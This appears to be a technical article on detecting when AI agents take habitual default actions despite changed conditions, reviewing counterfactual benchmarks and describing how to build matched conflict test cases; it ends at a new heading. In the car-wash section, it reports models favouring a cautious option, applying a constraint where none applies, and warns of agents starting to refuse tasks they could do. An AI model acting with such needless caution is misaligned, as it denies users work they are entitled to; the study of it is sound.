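# Detecting when AI agents act on the typical situation instead of the actual one

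## What it means for an agent to act on the typical situation

Suppose a calendar service has renamed the field for a meeting's start time from `start_time` to `begins_at`, and its documentation gives the new name. An AI agent reads the documentation but still fills in `start_time` when it books a meeting, which would have been right on most calendar services.

An agent is a language model that acts in steps. It calls a tool, such as a calendar or a file system, reads what the tool returns and then makes the next call. The software around the model, called the harness, passes the model its messages, runs its tool calls and keeps its memory, so the harness determines what information the model receives.

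The default situation is the set of conditions that hold in most examples of a task the model has seen, in training or in its own earlier work. For calendar tasks, these plausibly include a field called `start_time`. The actual situation is the set of conditions that hold in the current task, as its instructions, documentation and observations show them. A difference between the two is a deviation if it changes which action is right. The habitual action is the action that would be right in the default situation. A conflict case is a test case in which the habitual action is wrong and the agent has, or can get, the information that shows it is wrong.

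An agent acts on the typical situation instead of the actual one when three conditions hold together:

1. A deviation has changed which action is right.
2. The agent has the information that shows this, or can get it.
3. The agent takes the habitual action anyway.

If any one of these conditions is missing, the agent has made either a different kind of error or none at all. For example, if the service renames the field but still accepts the old name and stores the meeting correctly under either, an agent that writes `start_time` has made no mistake. A test that marks the agent down for using the old name is measuring tidiness.

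Suppose the calendar service renames a field overnight without updating its documentation, and it still accepts the old name but silently discards the value. If the agent has no way to open the stored meeting, it could not have known, and a careful human assistant would have done no better. If it can open the meeting, it could have found the problem with one call, so the failure counts against the agent. Testers will disagree most about what information an agent "can get". A line in a changelog that no page links to, for example, is only barely available. A reasonable standard is what the agent could find with its tools and budget, and it is wise to write down the path to the information before running the case. The harness can also limit what the agent can get. If it truncates a long document before the new field name appears, the agent never had that information, even if the file on disk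 is complete.

Finally, an agent may read the documentation, write `begins_at` correctly and still enter 15:00 for a meeting at 14:00. This is a simple slip, since the agent did not fill in the field out of habit.

The definition covers only behaviour, so a case counts whether the agent overlooked the new name or noticed it and took it for a misprint. An agent that tries the old name, gets an error message and corrects itself also meets all three conditions, though only for one call. Whether it should be penalised for that depends on how much harm a wrong call does.

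### Default worlds and counterfactual worlds

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models had learned general procedures, such as addition, or only the versions of them that are common in text. They described a task as a function *f*<sub>w</sub> that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a world *w*, the set of conditions assumed in the task. The default world is the set of conditions behind most instances of the task in text. A counterfactual world changes one of those conditions but keeps the general procedure the same. A model that has learned the general procedure should score about equally well in both worlds, provided the two versions are equally hard.

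Their simplest case is two-digit addition, such as 27 + 35, in base 10 and base 9. In base 10, seven plus five is twelve, which is one ten and two, so the last digit is 2 and the carry is 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1 = 6, and the answer is 62. In base 9, twelve is one nine and three, so the last digit is 3, the carry is still 1, and the answer is 63. (In base 10, this second sum is 25 + 32 = 57, which is six nines and three.) If a model is asked to add in base 9 and answers 62, it has added correctly but in base 10.

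Some sums cannot show whether a model is answering out of habit. For example, 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases because no column reaches nine. Wu and colleagues found the same problem when they asked models to write programs in an invented language, identical to Python except that list positions count from 1 instead of 0. Over the whole problem set, the share that GPT-4 solved at the first attempt fell from 87.4% to 68.2%. On the 53 problems where an ordinary Python solution fails under the new rule, it fell from 82.5% to 40.5%. The drop over the whole set was less than half as large because that set included problems where the change made no difference.

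A low score in the counterfactual world might also mean that the model did not process the changed condition. So each task included a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the condition. For base 9, the model had to give the next integer after a given one (10 follows 8).

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and a mid-sized PaLM-2 on 11 tasks. The table gives six results for GPT-4, the strongest of the four, from runs where it was prompted to think step by step.

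| Task | Default world | Counterfactual world | Default score | Counterfactual score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | Base 10 | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predicting a program's output | Lists count from 0 | Lists count from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | Normal setup | Knights and bishops swapped | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100.0% |
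| Finding the third card in the game SET | Normal rules | Rule for the number of symbols inverted | 100.0% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Locating objects from compass directions | Normal axes | Axes turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100.0% |
| Logical deduction | Premises that mostly fit common sense | Premises that violate it | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

The chess score is worse than it looks, since half of the openings were legal and guessing would give 50%. In the counterfactual world, the weaker models scored even lower than GPT-4 on five of the six tasks. On the compass task, all three beat GPT-4, and PaLM-2 reached 91.0%. The weaker models' low scores are also harder to interpret. Claude 1.3 fell from 98.7% in base 10 to 0.9% in base 9, but it also failed the base-9 check more than half of the time, so its errors reflect both habit and a failure to understand base 9.

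GPT-4's accuracy followed how common a base is rather than how close it is to ten. It scored 60.2% in base 8 and 74.0% in base 16, which programmers use, and did worse in base 9, which hardly anybody uses. Wu and colleagues concede that base 9 may be harder than base 10 because sums in a smaller base have more digits on average, but base 8 should then be harder still. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that familiarity explains much of the difference in accuracy.

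The addition scores are weaker evidence about habitual answers in the strict sense, because they count only correct answers. For the sum above, 62 is the habitual answer, but 64 would be marked equally wrong. A 90% pass rate on a separate check also does not establish that the model was taking base 9 into account while it worked on any particular sum. The gap between the bases narrowed when the prompt included 16 worked examples, with GPT-4 reaching 88.4% in base 9 and 99.9% in base 10. Either the examples taught it the procedure or they got it to use one it already had, and we cannot tell which from the scores. Wu and colleagues place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, noting that the models that did better in the default world mostly did better in the changed one as well.

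### Puzzles with the difficulty taken out

In 2025 several groups applied the idea to well-known puzzles, often making the puzzles easier. This largely rules out added difficulty as an explanation for failures, since a model that fails the trivial version may still solve the hard original.

*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a set of 158 pairs of text problems in Chinese. Each pair contains an original problem and a changed version. One original is a school problem that asks when two cars will meet if they start at the same moment from cities 300 km apart and drive toward each other at 60 and 70 km/h. They meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2.3 hours. In the changed version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the originals and 29.9% on the changed versions, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.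 The average drop across all the models tested was 52 percentage points.

The models may have treated the odd wording as a typing error and answered the question the user seemed to mean. When Yan and colleagues added an instruction saying that the problem was correct and should be taken literally, o1's score on the changed problems rose to 41.0%, so this explains some of its errors. Even with the instruction, the average drop was 47 points.

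In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) wrote trivial versions of 97 famous puzzles, which they called "unpuzzles", and tested ten models on them, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The two models that did best on the unpuzzles still did worse on them than on the originals. o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%. As a control, the researchers rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with the same logic in a different setting, so that a puzzle about chameleons changing colour became one about football fans changing teams. Every model did better on these disguised versions than on the ones that resembled the famous puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% against 55%, and o3 scored 80% against 75%. The familiar wording led the models to fail some easy problems that they were able to solve.

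The third study, *Phantom Recall* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025), shows how a test case can go wrong. The researchers made 149 variants of 25 puzzles. They describe accuracy on the originals as near-perfect, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%. In one variant, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction" and start walking. The intended answer is that they cannot collide. Models gave the classic answer of 75%, which is right when each ant picks a direction at random. But the wording is so odd that a sensible reader might take it for a garbled version of the original, and one model wrote that it was reading it that way. A wrong answer is clear evidence of the failure only when the changed condition is itself clear.

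These models are old now, and newer ones do better in some respects. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 30 riddles and on copies with the trick removed. Average accuracy was 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the copies. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest drop. The more reliably the models could recite a riddle from memory, the worse they did on its altered copy. However, all nine answered without extended reasoning, and people run most agents with it.

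Reasoning before answering seems to help, but not completely. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found an average accuracy of 0.96 on textbook probability problems and 0.59 on counterintuitive ones. ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive problems, at 0.84. The two sets are not matched versions of the same problems, so the gap is weak evidence of habit. Stronger evidence comes from an item that reverses the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle in which the contestant should switch doors. In the reversed version the contestant should stay, but several models still answered "switch".

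The most informative results on 2026 models come from a question that spread online in February of that year: "The car wash is 50 metres away, so should I walk or drive?" Many models said walk, although the car has to be there. *BrainBench* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 40% on questions of this type, and argues that the models know a car must be present to be washed but fail to use that knowledge. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 100 matched pairs, meaning pairs of test cases that are the same except for the deviation. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the hidden constraint and reverses the right choice.

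Claude Opus 4.6 never missed the constraint where it applied, but it also acted on the constraint in 18% of trials where it was absent. A test made up only of conflict cases would have given it a perfect score. GPT-5.4 missed the constraint in 8% of trials where it applied and acted on it in 31% of trials where it was absent. Human raters made these errors in about 4% and 10% of trials, and only one of the ten models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, told the two versions apart better than they did. The strongest models of early 2026 had therefore mostly stopped making the car-wash mistake on these pairs, partly because they generally favored the cautious option. These results predate the models released in the second half of 2026, so a tester with a newer model would have to run the pairs again.

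### A human parallel

People do something similar, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. In 1942, Abraham Luchins described how people who had solved several water-measuring problems by one method kept using it on later problems that had a much shorter solution. Merim Bilalić and colleagues reported in 2008 that a familiar solution could keep even expert chess players from finding a better one.

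*MedEinst* (2026) applies the term to medical diagnosis by language models. It reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the typical diagnosis in 60.9% of its trap cases, where subtle evidence supported a different one. The paper calls the effect a fundamental cognitive failure mode, which is a stronger claim than the scores support. They show that the models' behaviour resembles the human effect, but establishing a shared mechanism would require a different kind of evidence. Even the behaviour is not always similar. Fascendini and colleagues tested 100 people on the same riddles as the models. These people, who read the questions literally by default, scored 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered copies, the reverse of the models' pattern.

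### From answering to acting

A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, but an agent often has to fetch some of the information it needs, so the definition includes information that the agent can get. Before it acts, the agent can do a lookup, which means checking the documentation or the current state. This can keep it from acting on the typical situation out of habit, an option that a model answering from a bare prompt does not have. Testers can also distinguish an agent that never opens the documentation from one that reads the new field name but still writes the old one.

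Some evidence suggests that access to the facts helps. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers changed one or two values in real tables to contradict what models know about the world. They sorted the answers into those that matched the table, those that matched the real-world value and those that were wrong in some other way. This separates habitual answers from ordinary slips, which the base-9 scores could not do. Tools removed most of the answers that followed prior knowledge, and those that remained under the most extreme changes were about the populations of countries. Each set had only 20 such questions, and the models were given the table they were asked about, so the experiment did not test whether an agent looks for the facts when nobody has pointed it to the right page.

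The other change is that an agent's mistakes can have direct effects. A wrong answer to the car puzzle has no effect until somebody reads it, but booking a meeting at the wrong hour sends out invitations, and the agent's next steps may build on the mistake. The mistake may also go unnoticed, because a service can accept a malformed request and return a confirmation. *Just A Rather Very Intelligent Spoken Agent* (2026) presents JarvisBench, a test of agents that includes a calendar task. In that task, GPT-5.5 produced calendar files that looked valid but broke hard constraints, with clashes between attendees' appointments and meetings in blocked-out hours. This result doesn't show that habit caused the errors, since an agent can also lose track of a constraint during a long task.

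## Where the habits come from and which ones to test

To show that habit caused an error, a tester has to know what the agent usually does. Writing `start_time` is a habit only if the agent tends to write it when nothing in its context indicates otherwise. So the first step in designing a test is to choose a habit and confirm the agent has it.

Agents get habits from at least three sources. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of general text and picks up common facts, rules and conventions. Developers then often train it further on records of completed tasks, which can make it rely on particular tools and procedures. An agent can also form habits from its own earlier work, because the harness keeps giving the model a record of what it has already done.

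The simplest way to find a default is to run the task without the deciding detail. For the calendar service, a tester could remove the field names from the documentation, ask for a meeting 20 times and count how often the agent uses each field name. If it writes `start_time` 19 times, that is its default. If it writes several names about equally often, it has no strong habit here, and a conflict case built around `start_time` will reveal little.

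### Why training favours the usual action

A language model gives every possible next word a probability, based on the text so far. Training raises the probability of the word that actually came next. The penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it, so the penalty is almost zero for a confident correct prediction.

Suppose a model trains on 1,000 records of calendar bookings (the numbers are invented). The documentation in each record gives the field name, which is `start_time` in 990 of them and `begins_at` in the other 10. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible names has an average log loss of ln 100, or about 4.61. A model that ignores the documentation and always gives `start_time` 99% and `begins_at` 1% has an average loss of only 0.056. A model that reads the name from the documentation every time has a loss of zero. The habit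 alone removes almost 99% of the initial loss, leaving only about 1% for reading the documentation to remove. If all 1,000 records used `start_time`, the habit would bring the loss to zero, and reading the documentation could not lower it further.

When the trained model encounters the renamed field, the familiar cues make `start_time` more likely and the documentation makes `begins_at` more likely. The outcome depends partly on how often such cues and the documentation pointed to different names in training. Models often copy new names correctly because general text contains many different interfaces, and using the documentation helps predict the right names across them.

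The argument also applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a reward. If the tools never change, habit and careful reading earn the same reward. But here the model makes its own mistakes during training and loses reward for them, which may teach it to pay more attention to what the tools return.

### Evidence from inside a chess network

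None of this shows what happens inside a network when habit and evidence disagree. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies this in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. The network that proposes its moves has 15 layers, each revising the output of the one before. The researchers passed each layer's output directly to the stage that chooses a move, which showed what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer.

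In many puzzles with one clearly winning move, an intermediate layer chose that move but the full network played another. Among hard puzzles that require looking ahead, the researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% of them the network played a quiet move instead. Its late layers increasingly favored safe play, which is sensible in most positions.

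The network had looked ahead, at least in part, on the forgotten puzzles. The researchers could predict the third move of the winning line from the network's internal activity with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles, and disrupting that information made the winning move less likely. They then adjusted the activity of one late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this adjustment, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it gained 519 solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the adjustment must do more than uncover solutions the network had already found.

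When Sandmann and colleagues computed what the network would have been trained to play in the forgotten puzzles, the winning move received 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training method was not at fault either. The preference for safety probably came from ordinary positions and carried over to unusual ones.

This is good evidence that a network can find the right answer and still give the usual one, but Leela is not a language model. It receives the whole board and picks a move in a single pass. It reads no instructions or documentation, and it cannot write out its reasoning, check a tool's output and revise its choice. Its conflict was between calculation and a preference for safety, whereas an agent's is often between a habit and something it has read. So neither the percentages nor the preference for safety applies to agents, and the study doesn't show how often an agent works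 out the right action and then drops it. The closest evidence from language models that Sandmann and colleagues cite concerns false examples in a prompt and the tendency to agree with the user. In both cases, late layers overrode correct answers present in earlier layers.

### Habits from pretraining

Pretraining habits concern things that are common in text, such as the rules of chess or the capital of France. A single question is a poor way to find them, because a model asked "Is it X?" may simply agree. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze counted an answer as a model's belief only if the model gave it under every wording of the question and rejected the alternative.

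They then gave each model a passage that either agreed with its belief or contradicted it, and told the model to answer from the passage alone. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its belief in an implausible way. The conflict made little difference when the task was only to copy a sentence. This suggests that a renamed field, which the agent only has to copy, is a milder test of pretraining habits than a changed rule it has to reason with.

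A passage can also sway a model that has been told to answer from its own knowledge. When the researchers gave GPT-5.2 that instruction and a distracting passage, its accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction, and 71.8% with an implausible one, such as a dance party having caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos. The model was better at ignoring implausible claims. A tester should therefore choose plausible deviations, because an agent that rejects an absurd one may be showing good judgement.

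A tester who can see the probabilities a model gives to words can use perplexity as a rough gauge of how familiar a text is to the model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average penalty described above, and corresponds to the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports perplexities for a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Boards from the puzzle game Sokoban, written as rows of symbols, had a perplexity of 163.9, even though each square has only seven possible contents. Descriptions from ALFWorld, a game of household tasks written in plain English, had a perplexity of 6.0. Low perplexity means that the cues look familiar, and a habit is most likely to take over when they do. But perplexity doesn't show which action the model would take, so the tester still has to run the task with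 the detail left out.

### Habits from task records

Developers often improve an agent by fine-tuning it on records of a stronger model doing similar tasks. If the test uses the same tool names as the records, the agent can score well either by understanding the tools or by memorising their names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, separated these two explanations by changing only the names. In one version they replaced each name with a synonym, and in the other with a meaningless code such as `z1`. The agent still got a full description of every tool, and calls using the old names returned an error.

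The tests covered 16 environments. The clearest comparison is between the same model before and after fine-tuning, and the table shows this for Qwen3-8B. The last column gives how many calls per task, on average, used an old name in the synonym version.

| Environment | Fine-tuned? | Original names | Synonyms | Codes | Old-name calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | No | 46.0 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 0.00 |
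| | Yes | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.5 | 0.83 |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | No | 60.1 | 55.3 | 50.8 | 0.01 |
| | Yes | 86.2 | 67.1 | 59.5 | 3.69 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | No | 10.8 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 0.00 |
| | Yes | 86.4 | 80.4 | 84.7 | 0.04 |

On household tasks, fine-tuning raised the score by five points with the original names and lowered it by more than ten with new ones. With new names, the agent kept less than half of its gain on the science tasks and nearly all of it in the shop. Gu and colleagues suggest that agents memorise names when they have to learn many tools from limited data. The results fit that explanation, since there are 13 actions in the household environment, 26 in the science one and 2 in the shop, but this is only a correlation.

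Some striking failures occurred even in the shop. After the researchers renamed "click" to "press", one fine-tuned agent wrote "click", was told to use "press", and wrote "click" again.

Models that had not been fine-tuned almost never used the old names, with one exception. The database environment originally required the agent to put its query in a code block labelled `sql`, and the researchers changed the label. GPT-4o-mini still used the old label about once per task. This habit probably came from pretraining, because code blocks labelled `sql` are common on the web.

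To measure a default directly, Gu and colleagues also made the old and new names available side by side. Either name worked, so the agent's choice showed its preference and could not be a mistake. For each task they computed

(uses of the old name + 1) / (uses of the new name + 1)

and took the geometric mean over all tasks, which keeps a few very long tasks from dominating. A result of 1 means no preference. They also reversed the order in which the prompt listed the names, in case agents simply preferred the first. On the science tasks, fine-tuning raised the ratio from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma3-4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B.

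This check can also show that habit is the wrong explanation. In another version of the shop, the score of an older fine-tuned agent, AgentLM-13B, fell from 61.2 to 4.4 when the names changed to synonyms, but the agent showed no preference when both names were available. Something else must have contributed to the drop, though a tester who looked only at the scores would have blamed habit.

#### Imitation and reinforcement

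Reinforcement learning may produce weaker habits than fine-tuning on records, which is a form of imitation. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, then tested them with the same cards counting as 11, 12 and 13. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with the new values than those trained by imitation.

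Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for agents in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, to answer questions about places in Beijing with 12 tools. Then they changed the tools. The table gives accuracy over the whole test set. The three middle rows involve the tool for adult ticket prices.

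| Condition | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| The tool's description forbids its old use, and a new tool replaces it | 20.6% | 40.8% | 64.3% |
| The description gives a different discount | 28.0% | 68.9% | 92.3% |
| The tool replies that it is obsolete and names a replacement | 23.2% | 48.9% | 88.5% |
| The order in which tools depend on each other is reversed | 20.2% | 39.7% | 43.6% |

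Only about a third of the questions concern prices, so the imitation-trained model must have lost much more accuracy on the affected questions than the middle rows show. The model trained by reinforcement learning handled the new discount and the replacement notice almost perfectly, but it lost more than half of its accuracy when the order of the steps changed. It had apparently learned to read each tool's description while still relying on the usual order.

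Lv and colleagues write that the damage from imitation grows with further training, but on the forbidden tool the imitation-trained model improved from 21.1% at step 200 to 40.8% at step 800. The comparison also rests on one small model in one simple domain, so the advantage of reinforcement may be smaller elsewhere.

Two other studies suggest that reinforcement can leave strong habits of its own. In *ToolAnchor* (2026), Liu, Bi and colleagues gave three new tools for working with images to Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent trained by reinforcement to research questions with text tools. On 100 questions about images, the new tools accounted for 8% of Tongyi's calls, compared with 38% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size, and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tongyi averaged 24.2 web searches per question, compared with 5.1 for Qwen and 7.5 for Gemini.

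These counts show a preference for old tools, but web search was still allowed and sometimes useful, so a search was not necessarily a mistake. Tongyi also used one of the new tools, which describes an image, about as often as Gemini did. It mainly neglected the tools that locate an object and search for a cropped image.

Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make an agent's attempts more alike. In Sokoban, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed from 47.3% to 34.0%. In ALFWorld and WebShop, where the descriptions were more familiar, both measures improved. A tester who runs each case only once would not see that the attempts had become more alike.

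Agents can also learn routes and routines from task records. In *Align While Search*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025) placed a fine-tuned household agent in homes with familiar layouts but objects in different places. In 84.5% of its searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training. A fixed search order is reasonable when the agent has no clue where an object is, so a tester would have to provide a clue to turn this into a conflict case.

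### Habits from the agent's own earlier work

An agent that has called a tool the same way twenty times has twenty examples of that call in its context. Since the model predicts what comes next from the text so far, the twenty-first call is likely to look the same. Notes that the harness saves from one session to the next can have the same effect.

Gu and colleagues noticed something like this when they gave GPT-3.5 two names for each action in a grid-world game. Overall, the model only slightly preferred the original names, but within a task it tended to stay with whichever name it had used first. In many tasks it used the original name 20 times and never used the synonym. This may have been a habit, or something in the task itself may have favoured one name throughout. Both names worked, so the repetition did no harm, but such a habit could cause errors if the first name stopped working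 halfway through a task.

To find such a default, the tester can run the same step twice, once after the agent's full history and once in a fresh session with the same facts. If the agent acts differently, the history caused the difference. The tester can also write the history, for example by giving an agent a run of successful calls to a tool that is about to change. These habits will not appear if the session is too short or the harness deletes old steps.

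### What it takes to weaken a habit

The most direct remedy is to train on varied examples. Lv and colleagues altered 30% of their training records by renaming tools, inserting unexpected replies and adding tasks the agent could not complete. When a familiar tool's description forbade its old use, the imitation-trained model lost 50.4% of its normal accuracy without these changes and 4.1% with them. The changes also raised the share of impossible tasks it correctly declined from 0.2% to 99.6%.

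But each change mostly fixed its own problem. A model trained only with renamed tools lost 14.9% in the forbidden-tool test but declined just 2.1% of the impossible tasks. A model trained only with impossible tasks declined 99.2% of them but still lost 38.9% in the forbidden-tool test. So the developer has to anticipate the kinds of deviation the agent will meet and write correct responses to them. A tester should include kinds that the training left out and check that the agent hasn't started to refuse tasks it could do.

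Liu and colleagues instead corrected individual decisions. Stronger models examined Tongyi's failed attempts, picked a step where it went wrong and proposed a better one. Tongyi then continued from the proposed step. The researchers trained it on the proposals that led to success, then applied more reinforcement learning. Its score on the image questions rose from 16.6% to 28.8%, while reinforcement learning alone reached 21.6%. The method requires two stronger models as teachers and three new attempts per proposal, and the researchers discarded about 68% of the proposals. The final score doesn't show how much of the gain came from weakening the habits, because the teachers also corrected poor reasoning and bad searches.

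A third approach teaches the agent how its environment works before rewarding it for success. Chen and colleagues first trained models to describe the current state of a game and predict the next one. They also added the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to each description of the board. With both changes, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved Sokoban on a single attempt 59.8% of the time after reinforcement learning, compared with 25.6% for reinforcement learning alone. Most of the gain came from the coordinates, which raised success to 52.7% without the extra training stage. With both changes, success within eight attempts reached 69.5%, so the narrowing disappeared. But the training needs the true state after every move, which a live web service often can't supply. The researchers tested the approach only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, mostly in simple games.

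Some remedies need no training. Bae and colleagues had a language model keep a running estimate of where an object might be, update it after each observation and choose the next place to look by how much information looking there was likely to provide. This works for searches with a known list of places, but a renamed field would need a different design. Sun and colleagues found that repeating the supplied passage made models rely on it more, which helped when the task depended on the passage and hurt when it depended on the models' own knowledge.

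Varied training data looks like the best general choice because it addresses the cause of the habit. It also complicates testing, since an agent trained on thousands of renamed tools may pass every renaming test and still assume that steps come in the usual order.

### Matching the test to the habit

Testers often don't know what an agent was trained on. If they have a version of the model from before its later training, comparing it with the final version helps separate habits from pretraining from those learned from task records. Without that earlier version, they can still measure what the agent does by default and test it in a situation where that default is wrong.

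| Source of the habit | How to find the default | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Leave out the deciding detail and ask in several wordings | Change a well-known rule or fact in a plausible way, state the change clearly and make the agent reason with it |
| Task records | Offer the old and new tool names together, or compare the agent with the model before its later training | Rename a tool, change what it does or reverse the order of the steps, and document the change |
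| The agent's own earlier work | Run the same step with the full history and in a fresh session | Let one method succeed repeatedly, then change the conditions partway and give the agent a way to find out |

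## Building test cases in which the usual action is wrong: changed games and physical laws

Once a tester knows what an agent does by default, they can build conflict cases, in which that default is wrong. Board games and physics suit this well. Their rules are explicit, so a tester can change one and compute the new correct action. Models are also trained on a great deal of text about ordinary chess and mechanics, so their defaults there are likely to be strong.

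### The procedure

1. Choose a task the agent does well in its usual form, and run it to make sure.
2. Change one condition.
3. Keep everything else the same, including the wording, the tools and, as far as possible, the difficulty.
4. Work out the right action under the changed condition, and keep only the cases in which the habitual action is now wrong.
5. Check separately that the agent understands the change.
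6. Run both halves of each matched pair several times, each time in a fresh session.

For the calendar service, a pair would be the same booking request with two copies of the documentation, one using `start_time` and the other `begins_at`. If the agent often fails with `start_time` too, it is bad at booking meetings, and the tester can't use the pair to learn about habit. If the tester also changes the date format, either change could cause a failure.

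The third step is hard because a new rule can itself make a task harder, as base 9 may do for addition. One remedy is to choose a change that makes the task easier, as the trivial puzzles did. Another is to add cases where the new rule applies but the habitual action is still right. An agent that struggles with the new rule will do badly on both these and the conflict cases, whereas an agent that acts out of habit will do badly only on the conflict cases.

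The comprehension check can be too easy. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* reports that a small chess network trained only on ordinary games still made legal moves in chess variants. Legal moves are therefore poor evidence that a player understands a new rule. A better check is to ask the player for a consequence of the rule, such as which pieces a given capture would remove.

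### Why the filter matters

Skipping the fourth step causes problems, though testers may want to skip it because random cases are easy to generate and look representative. In a hypothetical example, a tester changes a rule and draws 1,000 random cases, and the habitual action is still right in 950 of them. One agent ignores the change completely, while another applies it every time but makes careless mistakes in 4% of all cases.

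| Invented agent | Right where habit still works (950 cases) | Right in conflict cases (50 cases) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the change | 950 | 0 | 95% |
| Applies the change, with some slips | 912 | 48 | 96% |

The two agents' overall scores differ by only one point, a gap that chance could easily produce with this many cases, but on the 50 conflict cases they score 0% and 96%. The programming test by Wu and colleagues was diluted in the same way.

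The filter has to depend on the rules and never on the tested agent's answers. If a tester keeps only the cases that one agent got wrong, that agent will seem to fail at everything, whatever caused its errors. A sample of the discarded cases is also worth running, to catch an agent that has started to expect a change everywhere, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in some of the car-wash pairs. The first agent's 100% failure rate doesn't predict how often it would fail in real use, which depends on how often conflicts come up there.

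### Atomic chess

In atomic chess, a variant played on the website Lichess, every capture sets off an explosion that removes the captured piece, the capturing piece and any other piece on the eight surrounding squares, except pawns. A player who blows up the enemy king wins at once. The board, pieces and notation are the same as in ordinary chess, so a written position looks the same in both games.

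Here is an invented position with White to move:

- White has a king on g1, a queen on d4 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2.
- Black has a king on g8, a rook on d8, a bishop on b7 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7.

In one position in ordinary chess, White's queen can take the rook on d8 and give checkmate, because Black's own pawns block the king's escape. In atomic chess, the same capture destroys both the queen and the rook but leaves the black king standing. Black's bishop then takes the pawn on g2, and White loses because the explosion reaches the white king on the next square. White should instead take the pawn on g7 with the queen, a move that blows up the black king in atomic chess but just gives the queen away in ordinary chess.

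*Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* (Co and Konuganti, 2026) uses 200 positions from Lichess, 100 from ordinary games and 100 from atomic ones. Co and Konuganti kept a position only if the best ordinary move was a severe blunder under atomic rules. The position above would pass this filter. *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, also by Co and Konuganti, explains that the filter's strictness can be adjusted. A stricter setting leaves fewer positions but a sharper conflict in each.

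Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 played the same positions under ordinary and atomic rules. Each model's score was its average Win% loss. Win% estimates a player's chance of winning, from 0 to 100, and the loss is how far a move lowers it compared with the best move available. In the invented position, taking the rook loses no points in ordinary chess but all 100 in atomic chess. On the real positions, the models' average loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times as large under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. The ratio alone doesn't measure how badly they played. A model that loses 3 points per move in ordinary chess would lose about 14 at the highest ratio, which is poor play but far from losing every game.

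Co and Konuganti also found that asking for more reasoning effort narrowed the gap between the two games but did not close it. Performance collapsed when they removed the statement of the atomic rule, so the models must have been using the rule, at least in part. When they compared the two games without the filter, the effect no longer appeared.

That last result is some evidence against the objection that the models are just worse at atomic chess because they have seen far less of it than ordinary chess. General weakness should also have produced a clear gap on the unfiltered positions. The objection does not go away entirely, because positions in which a natural capture is disastrous may be unusually sharp, so that any careless move does serious damage. The most direct evidence of habit would be the share of positions in which a model played the move that would be best in ordinary chess.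 The filter already computes that move for every position, so a tester can record this share with almost no extra work.

#### Refuting a move and then playing it

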